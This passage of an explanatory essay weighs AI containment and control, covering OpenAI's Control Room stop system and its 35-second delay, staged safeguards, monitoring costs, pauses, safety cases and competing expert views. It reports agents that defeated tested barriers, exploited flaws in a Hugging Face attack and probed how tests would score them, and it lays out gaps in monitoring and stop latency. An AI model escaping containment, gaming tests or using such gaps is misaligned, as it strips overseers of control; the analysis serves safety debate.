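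In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards from training to release. One of them is the Control Room, a central system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The delay exists because the machines that run the model store each permission to run for a short time before checking it again. OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay. Because the Control Room acts on those machines, it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into a program. If the Control Room fails, frontier models in research stop too.

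An agent that acts once every five seconds can take 1,800 actions in two and a half hours, but only seven in 35 seconds. However, OpenAI has used as many as 10,000 agents on one problem, and at the same speed they would take 70,000 actions in 35 seconds. The timing also starts only when a person or program gives the order. In September, about 18 minutes passed before a person began to check the alert.

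OpenAI relies on different safeguards as a model moves towards release:

| Stage | Who uses the model | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal use | Staff, in their ordinary work | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| Public release | Customers | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

Isolation is OpenAI's main safeguard only while few people can benefit from the model. The company knows least about the model's aims then, so strict limits make sense. Once staff and customers use the model, OpenAI depends more on the training and classifiers that it doesn't consider sufficient during research. It also tests models before each move to wider use, but it has to predict from those tests how the models will behave in settings with much broader access.

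### What the safeguards cost

OpenAI says the stronger security has brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimates that monitoring a model takes about 20% as much computing power as running it. The two-week pause and the September stoppage lasted about 25 days in total, or 7% of a year, but they applied to different work, and the total excludes longer delays to particular projects.

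These burdens are much smaller than the tenfold slowdown that Babcock and colleagues expected developers to reject, but a rival could still avoid them. Cotra therefore wants industry-wide rules that governments or other authorities enforce "uniformly and fairly", so that a careful laboratory doesn't fall behind a careless one.

Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after the summer's incidents. In August it made its blocking classifier the default in Claude Code. On November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining (the long first stage of training) by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

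A pause helps if developers use the time to lower the chance of an attempt or of its success. It doesn't fix a flaw that nobody looks for, and training can resume with the same risk as before. OpenAI said in its August announcement that it wanted to validate its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment before starting its largest run, but it set no measurable standard for either.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, is an attempt to make such decisions more systematic. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The aviation and nuclear power industries rely on them. OpenAI believes developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It regards a full safety case as a distant goal, however, because each new level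 of AI ability brings hard-to-predict behaviour.

### What role should containment have?

People disagree about containment partly because they have different agents in mind. Babcock and colleagues wanted a container only for testing, to use while researchers looked for a lasting way to make AI safe. OpenAI's research stage is close to that plan, since the company isolates a model most strictly while it is still learning how the model behaves. The plan is sound if the container holds throughout the tests and the results remain valid outside it. Anthropic's audits of early Mythos Preview models showed that the second condition is hard to meet.

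Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, argues that containment has to come before alignment because people cannot steer a system they do not control. He uses the term broadly, and his 2023 book *The Coming Wave* also discusses audits, laws and treaties as ways to contain technology. Starting with containment makes sense when a model's aims are unknown, because developers need some protection while they try to align it. But alignment cannot wait until containment is complete. If Cotra is right, containment gets less reliable as the agent improves, so developers have limited time to work on alignment safely.

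The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect ordinary safeguards to provide much of the protection. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they recommend methods engineers already use, such as audits, monitoring, fail-safes and giving each program only the access it needs. They also doubt that it is useful to plan around a single superintelligence that must be kept under control.

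Much of what went wrong in 2026 supports them. Shared passwords, neglected warnings and open connections are ordinary faults that better routine security could have prevented at little cost. But ordinary security usually assumes that skilled attackers are scarce and work at human speed. OpenAI's agents were neither scarce nor limited to human speed, so ordinary security would at least have to work much faster.

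Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, mainly assesses other people's arguments in the dispute. His account of the Hugging Face attack contains evidence for both sides. Even a well-run company might have missed the unknown flaws that the agents used, but it would not have missed the known flaw that OpenAI left open. Because both kinds of flaw contributed, the attack can't show how the same agents would have fared against a competent defence.

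Ritika Verma (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with AI's capabilities, and that people cannot contain what they cannot see. OpenAI has become faster at detection, taking minutes in September compared with more than two months in the summer. But those times include only the cases that somebody eventually noticed. Detection also has to lead to action before the harm is done, since an alarm that sounds a minute after a file is stolen cannot undo the theft.

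Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that better safeguards would not make it acceptable to build superintelligence now. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they predict that a superintelligence made with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and they call for an international halt. If they are right about the damage, even one expected breach in a million runs would be far too many, and nobody could study the first failure, rebuild the system and try again, as OpenAI could after its agents' mistakes.

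The incidents of 2026 partly support this position, because agents defeated barriers that their developers had tested. But they don't establish its most important premise, that a superintelligence would have both the motive and the ability to kill everyone. Most of OpenAI's agents were trying to find out how a test would score them. A halt would also depend on restrictions, in this case on companies and governments, and these would have to hold against people with strong reasons to get around them.
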